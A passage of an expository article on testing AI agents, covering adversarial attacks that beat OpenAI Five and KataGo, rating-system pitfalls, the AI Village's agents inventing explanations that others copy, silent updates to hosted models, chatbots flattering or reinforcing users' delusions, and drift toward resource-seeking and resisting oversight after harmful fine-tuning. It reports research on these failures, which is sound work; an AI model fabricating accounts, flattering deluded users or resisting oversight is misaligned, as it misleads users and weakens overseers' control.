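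Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 games it played against 3,193 teams. The human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins, usually because it was losing. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win came after 459 games, about six hours in. 29 teams won a total of 42 games, and one team won ten in a row. If humans had only the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten straight wins would almost never happen, so this team must have found a weakness.

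ONE Esports' *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team did it. Its players avoided large fights, where OpenAI Five was strong, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They intercepted the computer-controlled soldiers that OpenAI Five needed to attack their base effectively. They also used invisibility to escape, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend its main building. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains, so a plan that worked once would keep working.

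Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works against hand-programmed bots. This fairly describes most teams' experience. But the average team played only 2.3 games, so the 99.4% win rate mostly measures how OpenAI Five did against people who had barely begun to study it. The teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, which implies about six games each. Some of that difference is selection, since a team that plays more has more chances to win once. OpenAI could have separated selection from learning by reporting the win rate for each team's first game, fifth game and so on.

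OpenAI retired the system after the event, so it had no chance to train against the winning strategy and play again. Brockman thought OpenAI Five could learn to deal with invisibility, but that its hand-written components, such as the rules for buying items, would remain a weakness however long it trained.

### Attack and defence in Go

KataGo, a leading open-source program for the board game Go, has been through several such rounds. It learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of steps in that search is measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players.

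In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat the Go program KataGo. Each attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training took about 20 GPU-days (days of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip), 0.13% of what KataGo's training had used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

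Researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. This "cyclic" attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% as much as training KataGo.

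In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. This stopped the existing attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days and it began winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the sequence against later versions:

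| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 96% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Same attacker | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Cyclic, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, also trained on positions from the two attacks above | Cyclic, retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

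In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't capture a stone in return because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The defences did make the attacks harder. The original cyclic attacker won 72% of its games against the 2022 version even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The retrained attacker won only 17.5% against the May 2023 version at 100,000 visits, though it played just 40 games. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports a win rate of 27% against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits. At the same number of visits, the win rate against the May 2024 version was 56%. The attackers were also different, so that rise doesn't prove that the newer KataGo was easier to beat.

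Tseng and colleagues also ran their own arms race, starting from the 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of games against each attacker from the earlier rounds. An evaluator who used those attackers as a frozen panel would have concluded that the problem was almost solved.

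The final KataGo could still be beaten. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained without exposure to any of the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the final KataGo. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection when it had time to search. More rounds might have added protection, but each round took a lot of computing because training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

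Another possible cause was the type of neural network, which processes mainly small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points directly. A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% at 512 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two designs and substantially reduced the cyclic attacker's success rate, which had been 70%. But that attacker already existed, and Tseng and colleagues' main finding is that a defence against a known attack can fail as soon as someone trains a new attacker.

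The trained attackers all had an advantage because KataGo stayed frozen while they practised and they could query it as often as they liked. Few companies would give a rival that much access to a bargaining agent. Tseng and colleagues suggest defending the program by updating it while an attacker is still looking for an exploit, which would remove part of that advantage.

People, however, have used the attack with much less access. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the cyclic attack from game records and won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the research team. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the attack against several other Go programs.

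In July 2026, KataGo played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. KataGo gave Shin a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reports that Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by four and a half points after choosing an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He then won the third game and the match.

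PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which is true at most of official matches. Shin seems to have adapted between games, but three games are too few to be sure, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least two of three half the time. Protecting a head start is ordinary good play, so the match provides little evidence about whether the cyclic weakness remains. The newest KataGo version in the attack experiments dates from May 2024, and testing a current version would require training a new attacker.

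### Why KataGo's rating didn't predict its losses

Wang and colleagues' two attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, even though KataGo easily beats any amateur who plays normally.

Ratings can't represent this loop, just as they can't represent the one Balduzzi and colleagues found among earlier Go programs. Suppose KataGo beats an amateur 999 times in 1,000, and the amateur beats the attacker nine times in ten. Under Elo-type ratings, odds multiply, so KataGo should be a favourite over the attacker by 999 × 9, or about 9,000 to 1. But the cyclic attacker won 97% of its games against the unpatched 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

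KataGo had earned its reputation against people and programs that were trying to play good Go. It trained against copies of itself, which had the same weakness and so never exploited it. Some researchers had expected such loops to disappear among very strong players, because the strongest would beat everyone else. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely remaining explanation for the weakness, since changing the type of network didn't remove it.

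A rating reflects an average over the reference population D, whereas an attacker searches for the counterpart c that makes J(π, c) as low as possible. J can be almost arbitrarily low for some counterpart even when the average is high, especially if nobody in D is looking for weaknesses. It therefore helps to report how much effort a successful attack took. For example, the new attacker passed a 60% win rate against the final KataGo from the nine-round experiment, at 256 visits, after 500 GPU-days.

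### Leaderboards where the players keep changing

Google's Game Arena, on its Kaggle platform, applies the contest format to language models. It opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models, but the final rankings were to come from a much larger set of games in which every model plays every other, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Google planned over a hundred matches per pair. According to Chessdom, the organisers reported more than 40 per pair for the first chess rankings. The models received the position as text and had no tools. OpenAI's o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, and xAI's Grok 4 was second with 1395.

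On the standard Elo scale, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and o3's lead of 291 points means 84%. (Chess rankings count a draw as half a win.)

There are two common ways to estimate the ratings. The traditional Elo method updates them after each game:

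R_A ← R_A + K × (result − P(A beats B))

In the Elo formula, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single game can move the rating. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits human players because those games better reflect their current skill. But as the researcher Roland Daynauth points out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), AI models don't change between releases and can play many games at once. If two snapshots play 100 games, the order of the results affects their Elo ratings even though it has nothing to do with their skill.

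The Bradley-Terry method has the same probability formula but uses all the games together to find the ratings that make the observed results most likely. LMArena has a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Its software, *Arena-Rank*, estimates ratings with the Bradley-Terry method and gives each one an uncertainty range. In one example, o3 has a rating of 1,079 with a range from 1,073 to 1,086, so its one-point lead over a version of GPT-4o is too small to show which model is better.

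Only differences between ratings affect the probabilities, so adding 500 points to everyone would change no prediction. The organisers have to fix the scale somehow, and many hold the pool's average constant. An agent's rating can then fall because somebody else joined. Suppose A beats B 76% of the time, and a newcomer, C, beats A 76% of the time:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only, average held at 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,400 | – |
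| C joins, average held at 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| B then leaves, average held at 1,500 | 1,400 | – | 1,600 |
| C joins, B held at 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,800 |

A's rating falls by 200 points over the first three rows, although its play doesn't change. In the last row, B is an anchor, an unchanging player whose rating the organisers keep fixed, and A's rating stays where it was.

DuelLab's *About this benchmark*, which describes a small leaderboard of this kind, warns that each score is relative to the pool for that game. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a later chess ranking with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models. This comparison is sound if both generations play in the same pool. Otherwise, the organisers would need an anchor, or another player that had played both generations, to link the ratings.

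Berner and colleagues tracked OpenAI Five's progress by using the TrueSkill rating system to rate each version against a fixed set of reference agents, or anchors. A random player had a rating of 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points meant an 80% chance of winning. Anchors make ratings from different dates comparable only if the game also stays the same, and Dota 2's publisher kept changing it. The researchers rated every version on the final edition of the game, so earlier versions played under rules they hadn't trained for, and their ratings were probably too low.

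An anchor also has to be reasonably close in strength to the players it helps to rate. With 100 games and no draws, a rating difference has a standard error of about 35 points if the two sides are evenly matched. If one side wins 99% of the time, the standard error is about 175 points, and if it wins every game, the method can't give an upper limit on the difference. Organisers who expect rapid progress therefore need several anchors of increasing strength. Programs that they can store and run themselves are safer anchors than hosted models.

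Even with an anchor, the gap between two agents can depend on who else is playing. Suppose A and B split their games evenly. C then joins, loses 90% of its games against A, and wins half of its games against B. With equal numbers of games per pair, the Bradley-Terry method puts A 100 points above B, which implies that A should win 64% of their games, although it still wins only 50%. Holding C's rating constant would shift A and B together and leave the gap at 100 points.

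To avoid this, the organisers can rate each new agent only on its games against a stated panel of anchors, so that agents that join later can't alter its score. They should also publish the results for each pairing.

### The AI Village

The research project AI Digest launched the AI Village in 2025. In the Village, language-model agents share a group chat, email and documents, and each has its own computer. Kozobarich (2026) followed its daily runs as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight. The number of pairs that can influence each other therefore rose from 6 to 351, and daily working time from 8 agent-hours to 216.

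The agents spend one to three weeks on a shared goal, such as opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty or forecasting the effects of AI. Every few weeks they choose their own goals instead. Kozobarich calls the Village a field site because it has no formal benchmark and nobody tries to hold conditions constant.

Most of the failures that Kozobarich describes come from memory. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. This process tends to keep facts but lose doubts and reasons. An agent may note that it has checked a document and later treat the matter as settled, although the check was incomplete. Within a session, it can often catch such a mistake by looking at its action log, but after several summaries only the conclusion remains. Sometimes an agent fills a gap with an invented explanation,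 and other agents copy it into their own records and act on it.

A test with one agent could reveal the bad summary but not its spread to the other 26. A short test might miss even the summary, because the memory file needs time to grow. The agents' response to the problem was also hard to foresee. They wrote onboarding guides, handoff notes and lists of lessons learned, but they didn't direct new agents to the guides, and they kept rediscovering the same lessons. Even after they could search the Village's history, the records had little effect on what they did. Kozobarich compares this with TerraLingua, a study of agents in a simulated world, in which written records stabilised knowledge only when other agents reused them.

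These observations are good evidence that such failures can happen in a group of current agents. They can't be used to estimate how common the failures are, because an observer tends to write about the most striking episodes. They also can't be used to identify which model was responsible, because the agents Kozobarich quotes ran on models from several companies, including Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4, and the group's membership, working hours, tools and goals all changed as it grew.

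Suppose a new model joins on the day the agents' goal changes from forecasting to fundraising, and the agents start sending twice as many messages. Fundraising may require more messages. The group also has one more agent, the older agents have another week of notes, and they may be reacting to the newcomer's first messages in a way that will wear off. Knowing exactly when each model joined or left would narrow down the possible causes, but it couldn't separate the effects of changes that happened together.

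The organisers could learn more about causes without turning the Village into a fully controlled experiment. They could occasionally repeat an old goal, with the same instructions and tools, to see how the group's performance had changed. They could also add new models at random points within a goal instead of between goals. With enough arrivals, the average change after each one would then reflect the new model more than whatever else was changing at the time. An extra agent of any kind might have much the same effect, so they could sometimes add another copy of a model already there for comparison.

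The unread guides would be even easier to study. The organisers could give a random half of the new agents a link to the guide in their first prompt, then count how often each half repeated a mistake the guide warns about. Because the agents share a chat, those with the link might tell the others what they read, so the comparison would work better in separate copies of the Village.

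## Changes in hosted models, observed from outside

The organisers of the AI Village know when they add a model, but an operator whose agent deals with another company's agent often can't tell when the other agent's model changes. This is because the provider hosts the model and can alter it without changing its name.

Developers usually reach hosted models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Each request names a model and goes to an endpoint, the address where a provider serves that model. Some names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refer to a snapshot, a version meant to stay the same. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot. DeepSeek has kept the alias deepseek-chat in service since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes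 on those releases. A silent update, by contrast, is an undisclosed change that affects a served system's behaviour, so outsiders can find it only by testing.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study measures the effect of replacing a model and not whether a fixed name was stable. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

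| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers identified correctly | 84% | 51% |
| Programs that passed their tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions answered | 98% | 22% |
| Correct answers from an agent that searched Wikipedia | 1% | 38% |
| Medical exam questions answered correctly | 87% | 82% |

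The June model wrote better programs than the March model, but far fewer of them ran because it put formatting marks around its code, which the testing site rejected. Format also seems to explain part of the jump in the Wikipedia row. In one example, the March model found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the agent's software couldn't read.

A few stray characters around a program, which a person would ignore, may cause an error in another agent's software. Similarly, if a seller's new model starts putting its price in the middle of a sentence, a buyer's agent that expects only a number could lose the deal, even if the new model is better at bargaining.

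*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected that people were confusing capability with behaviour, since a model may have an ability that a given prompt doesn't elicit. It also pointed out that the original test of whether the models could identify primes used only prime numbers. The March model usually guessed "prime" and the June model usually guessed "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a large loss of skill.

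The figures in the table come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites, which partly answers this objection. Always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the March model's 84% shows some ability to tell primes from composites. But most of the drop came from the June model not following an instruction to reason step by step. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March model scored 60% and the June model 51%.

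Individual answers can also change more than the average score does. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. To estimate how much of such a change is due to chance, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

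### Detecting a change from one token

Running a benchmark often enough to catch every change is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Further training or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so either one tends to shift these numbers even if it has nothing to do with the letter "x".

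The numbers also vary a little between identical requests, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' and may send it to different hardware. The method therefore compares two sets of N responses, for example from yesterday and today. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in one set and bᵢ its average in the other, the test statistic is

d = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

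where n is the number of different tokens that appear in either set. For instance, if there are two tokens and their averages move from −1.2 to −1.5 and from −0.8 to −0.7, then d = (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. When a token is missing from one response's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

A permutation test shows whether d is larger than chance would produce. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which set a response came from. The tester therefore pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, and computes d again. The tester repeats the split many times, and the p-value is the share of splits in which d is at least as large as the observed value. If this happens in only 3 of 1,000 splits, the p-value is 0.003 and the tester has good reason to think something changed.

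Chauvin and colleagues checked the method on 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They made the copies by training the models further, deleting some of their weights or adding noise. Comparing an original with an altered copy gave a larger d than comparing the original with itself about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test with 100 algebra questions and 67% for a method that compares longer replies. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test and $146 for the method that compares longer replies. The new method could detect a single step of ordinary further training, though it had more trouble detecting changes made with LoRA adapters, which alter a model much less.

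### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. Because they couldn't know when a provider had changed something, they used a much stricter rule than in the laboratory. They compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if d was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

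| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Combined years of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Four others | 3 | 0.7 | 17 | 4.6 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can't tell from the published weights what a hosting company is running, though they might expect these models to be the most stable. When the researchers asked about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

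At 0.86 changes a year, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing at least once in three months. If an agent has ten counterparts, each on a separate endpoint, the chance that at least one endpoint changes in that time is 88%. This assumes that changes are independent, which isn't quite true, since two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid versions of a model. The 189 endpoints also aren't a random sample of the models behind deployed agents, because they all had to return log probabilities.

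OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no reported changes over 6.9 years of combined observation, compared with about six expected at the average rate. This is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 changes a year per endpoint (95% confidence), and smaller changes could have stayed below the reporting threshold.

A change in log probabilities could come from new weights, lower numerical precision to save money, a different system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) or new hardware. Log probabilities don't show what caused the change or whether the model got better or worse. In one case at Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

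The method can also miss changes. A provider could make replies shorter without altering their first token, and a filter that acts only on certain topics wouldn't react to the letter x. A fault may also affect too few requests to be detected. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 16% of requests reach a different model, the average log probabilities move by only 16% of the difference between the two models, which might not be enough to trigger a report.

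Many endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the model's text. It finds prompts on which a model is nearly tied between two possible tokens, so that even a small change to the model can alter which one it writes. This costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

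### The same alias two months apart

A tester who detects a change in a hosted model also needs to know how it affected the model's behaviour. For example, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, using conversations in which another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. A grader counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help, giving more weight to stronger instances.

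The researchers ran 14 of these conversations with gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with SpiralBench's mid-August run of the same 14 prompts. SpiralBench is the benchmark they had based their study on. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

The difference between the two teams' GPT-5 results most likely comes from a change in the model rather than from differences in the teams' software, because both teams also tested chatgpt-4o-latest and its results were about the same in August and October. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the size of the change precisely. Both model names contain "latest", which marks them as aliases, so OpenAI had not promised that either model would stay the same.

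Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants hold the conversations on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, although OpenAI provides that API endpoint for developers to test the model used in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website than through the API, but the difference was smaller. Testing a counterpart's model through the API may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves inside a product, even on the same day.

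*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's endpoints changed twice while the researchers were designing the evaluation, and Google retired earlier versions as it released new ones. On topics involving physical violence, the final version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. This made the model safer, but it also meant that the earlier scores no longer described the current version.

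### How small a change a behaviour test can detect

A 50-point change in a score is hard to miss, but to detect a smaller one, a tester has to know how much the score would vary if the model stayed the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test with a stated precision. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down.

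Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task requires, and 30 about whether it would accept human oversight. Each question came in six wordings. Another 35 questions asked for help with something harmful. A second language model classified each answer as aligned or not.

Kaplan first checked how noisy the test was by asking each model every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions of the models, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero twice for the self-interest questions, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about two such errors in 40 intervals.

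The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection). On the self-interest questions, it ranged from about 3 percentage points for the most consistent model to 11 for the least consistent, and on the 35 harmful requests, from 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so a better classifier would have helped very little.

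To check that the test could find real drift, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice. Some of the advice used to train each copy was subtly harmful. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
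|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The weights are identical within each column. The only difference is whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering. At 75%, someone who tested only with reasoning on would have concluded that the harmful training had no effect. (The drop of 4.7 points at 25% is less than the 8 points that the test could reliably detect with reasoning off.)

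Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a counterpart can behave very differently without any change to its snapshot. Kaplan tested two small open models and caused the drift deliberately. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often providers' own updates cause drift, but it sets a useful standard for studies that try to measure this.

### A result that vanished and came back

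Even a large, clear change in results may not come from the provider. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that chose among 11 strategies for answering questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a standard answer, and the agent gave the strategy more weight if its answer won and less if it lost.

Liu wanted to know whether practice on one kind of task carried over to another. The measure, called coupling, compares the strategy weights of an agent that trained on text tasks and then visual tasks, w_T→V, with those of an agent that trained only on visual tasks, w_V:

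coupling = ‖w_T→V − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the coupling is zero only if both agents end with identical weights. It averaged 1.18 in eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight of a second set of runs in June. On 27 June it was nonzero again, averaging 1.25 in five runs with the original settings and 1.01 in five with a slightly different update rule. All these runs requested the same snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

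Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. This isn't established, because the requests went through resellers, which could have sent them to a different model. The May runs and the June runs that gave zero used a reseller called api2d, and the 27 June runs used another called DMXAPI. Liu at one point describes the 27 June runs as a replication on the official API, but writes in the paper's limitations that nobody attempted one. If OpenAI was responsible, it must have changed a dated snapshot and then restored it, or something close to it, within weeks.

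Coupling was exactly zero in all eight runs, which suggests an even simpler explanation, that the agents' strategy weights never changed. Each agent picks strategies at random and adjusts a weight after every judgement, so even random judgements would have left the two agents with different weights. The weights could have stayed fixed if the reseller returned errors or replies that Liu's software couldn't read. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu discarded scores of exactly zero as a data artefact.

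Resellers are a known problem in research. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial API services used in 187 academic papers and audited three of them. It found inconsistent behaviour and signs that some endpoints were serving a different model from the one they advertised. There is no evidence that Liu's two resellers substituted models, but the study does not rule it out.

Liu could have narrowed down the cause by sending some of the same requests to OpenAI on the same day, saving every raw reply, and running a second judge on a locally stored model. If the local judge's coupling had also dropped to zero, the fault would have been in the experiment's own software. Such checks are useful in other evaluations too, since language models also graded the agents in ALSO's conversations and in MCPEvol-Bench. If a judge changes between two tests, an unchanged agent can appear to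 have got better or worse.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders would need less detective work if providers published what they changed. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about versions, change notes, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The average was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points with 23, and Meta had the fewest with 8. These are some of the individual results:

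| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documented snapshots that users can request | 5 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match the served model to its published evaluation | 0 |

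The last row matters most to anyone who relies on a published test. OpenAI's long system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which result. Anthropic comes closest to doing so, since its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. But some of the card's dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions, and outsiders still cannot check that the API serves the model the card describes.

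Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the deployment is identical to the one they tested.

Two agents running models with the same name can behave differently, or stop working months apart, if different companies host the models. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API doesn't. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September.

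The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a provider changes its models often. One person assigned all the scores, although a second researcher checked the supporting evidence.

Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change should oblige a provider to act. Current regulations use phrases such as "material change" without defining them clearly. The proposal replaces these with three kinds of trigger:

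- **Capability:** if an update shifts benchmark results by more than a set amount, significantly changes what the model refuses to do, or adds a dangerous ability, the provider repeats the full evaluation.
- **Drift:** if answers to a large fixed set of prompts move by more than a set amount, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Component:** if the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the tools or the computing budget for reasoning, it discloses the change within a fixed time.

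Kaplan's results support the component trigger, because switching off reasoning shifted one copy's behaviour by about 30 points without changing its weights. They also show that the "set amounts" would need to match what the regulator's test can detect. A 5-point limit on refusals would be of little use if the test had only 35 questions and couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than 11 points. Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds open and warn that providers might tune their models to the official prompts while behaviour drifts on other prompts. They suggest changing the official prompts regularly or keeping some secret.

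Outside testers also face a legal obstacle. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad bans on using the service to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

### Testing an update before adopting it

A company that uses a hosted model can vet updates without waiting for regulators. Chishti and colleagues suggest that it write down what its application needs from the model, test each kind of risk separately, and adopt an update only if it meets every requirement. They call this last step a compatibility gate. In their example, a company that uses a model to write server software might require that at least 95% of the database programs pass their tests, all the structured data follow the required format, and none of the code fail a security check.

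Setting a separate requirement for each area prevents gains in one from hiding losses in another. For example, GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot would have passed a test of whether its code was correct but failed a test of whether the code ran as delivered.

Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times through Anthropic's website. Database and login functions mostly stayed reliable from one model to the next, but structured data often changed. Some models returned empty results or added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security-related test the next, which the researchers took as a possible sign of an unannounced change. It might equally have been chance, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

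With so few runs, a gate often gives the wrong result. Suppose a company requires a 95% pass rate, so it runs 25 tests and allows one failure. A model whose true pass rate is 97% would fail this gate 17% of the time, and one whose true rate is only 90% would get through 27% of the time. Even under a rule that allows no failures, a model that writes unsafe code 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing 50 security tests in a row. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that someone still needs to work out how many runs are enough.

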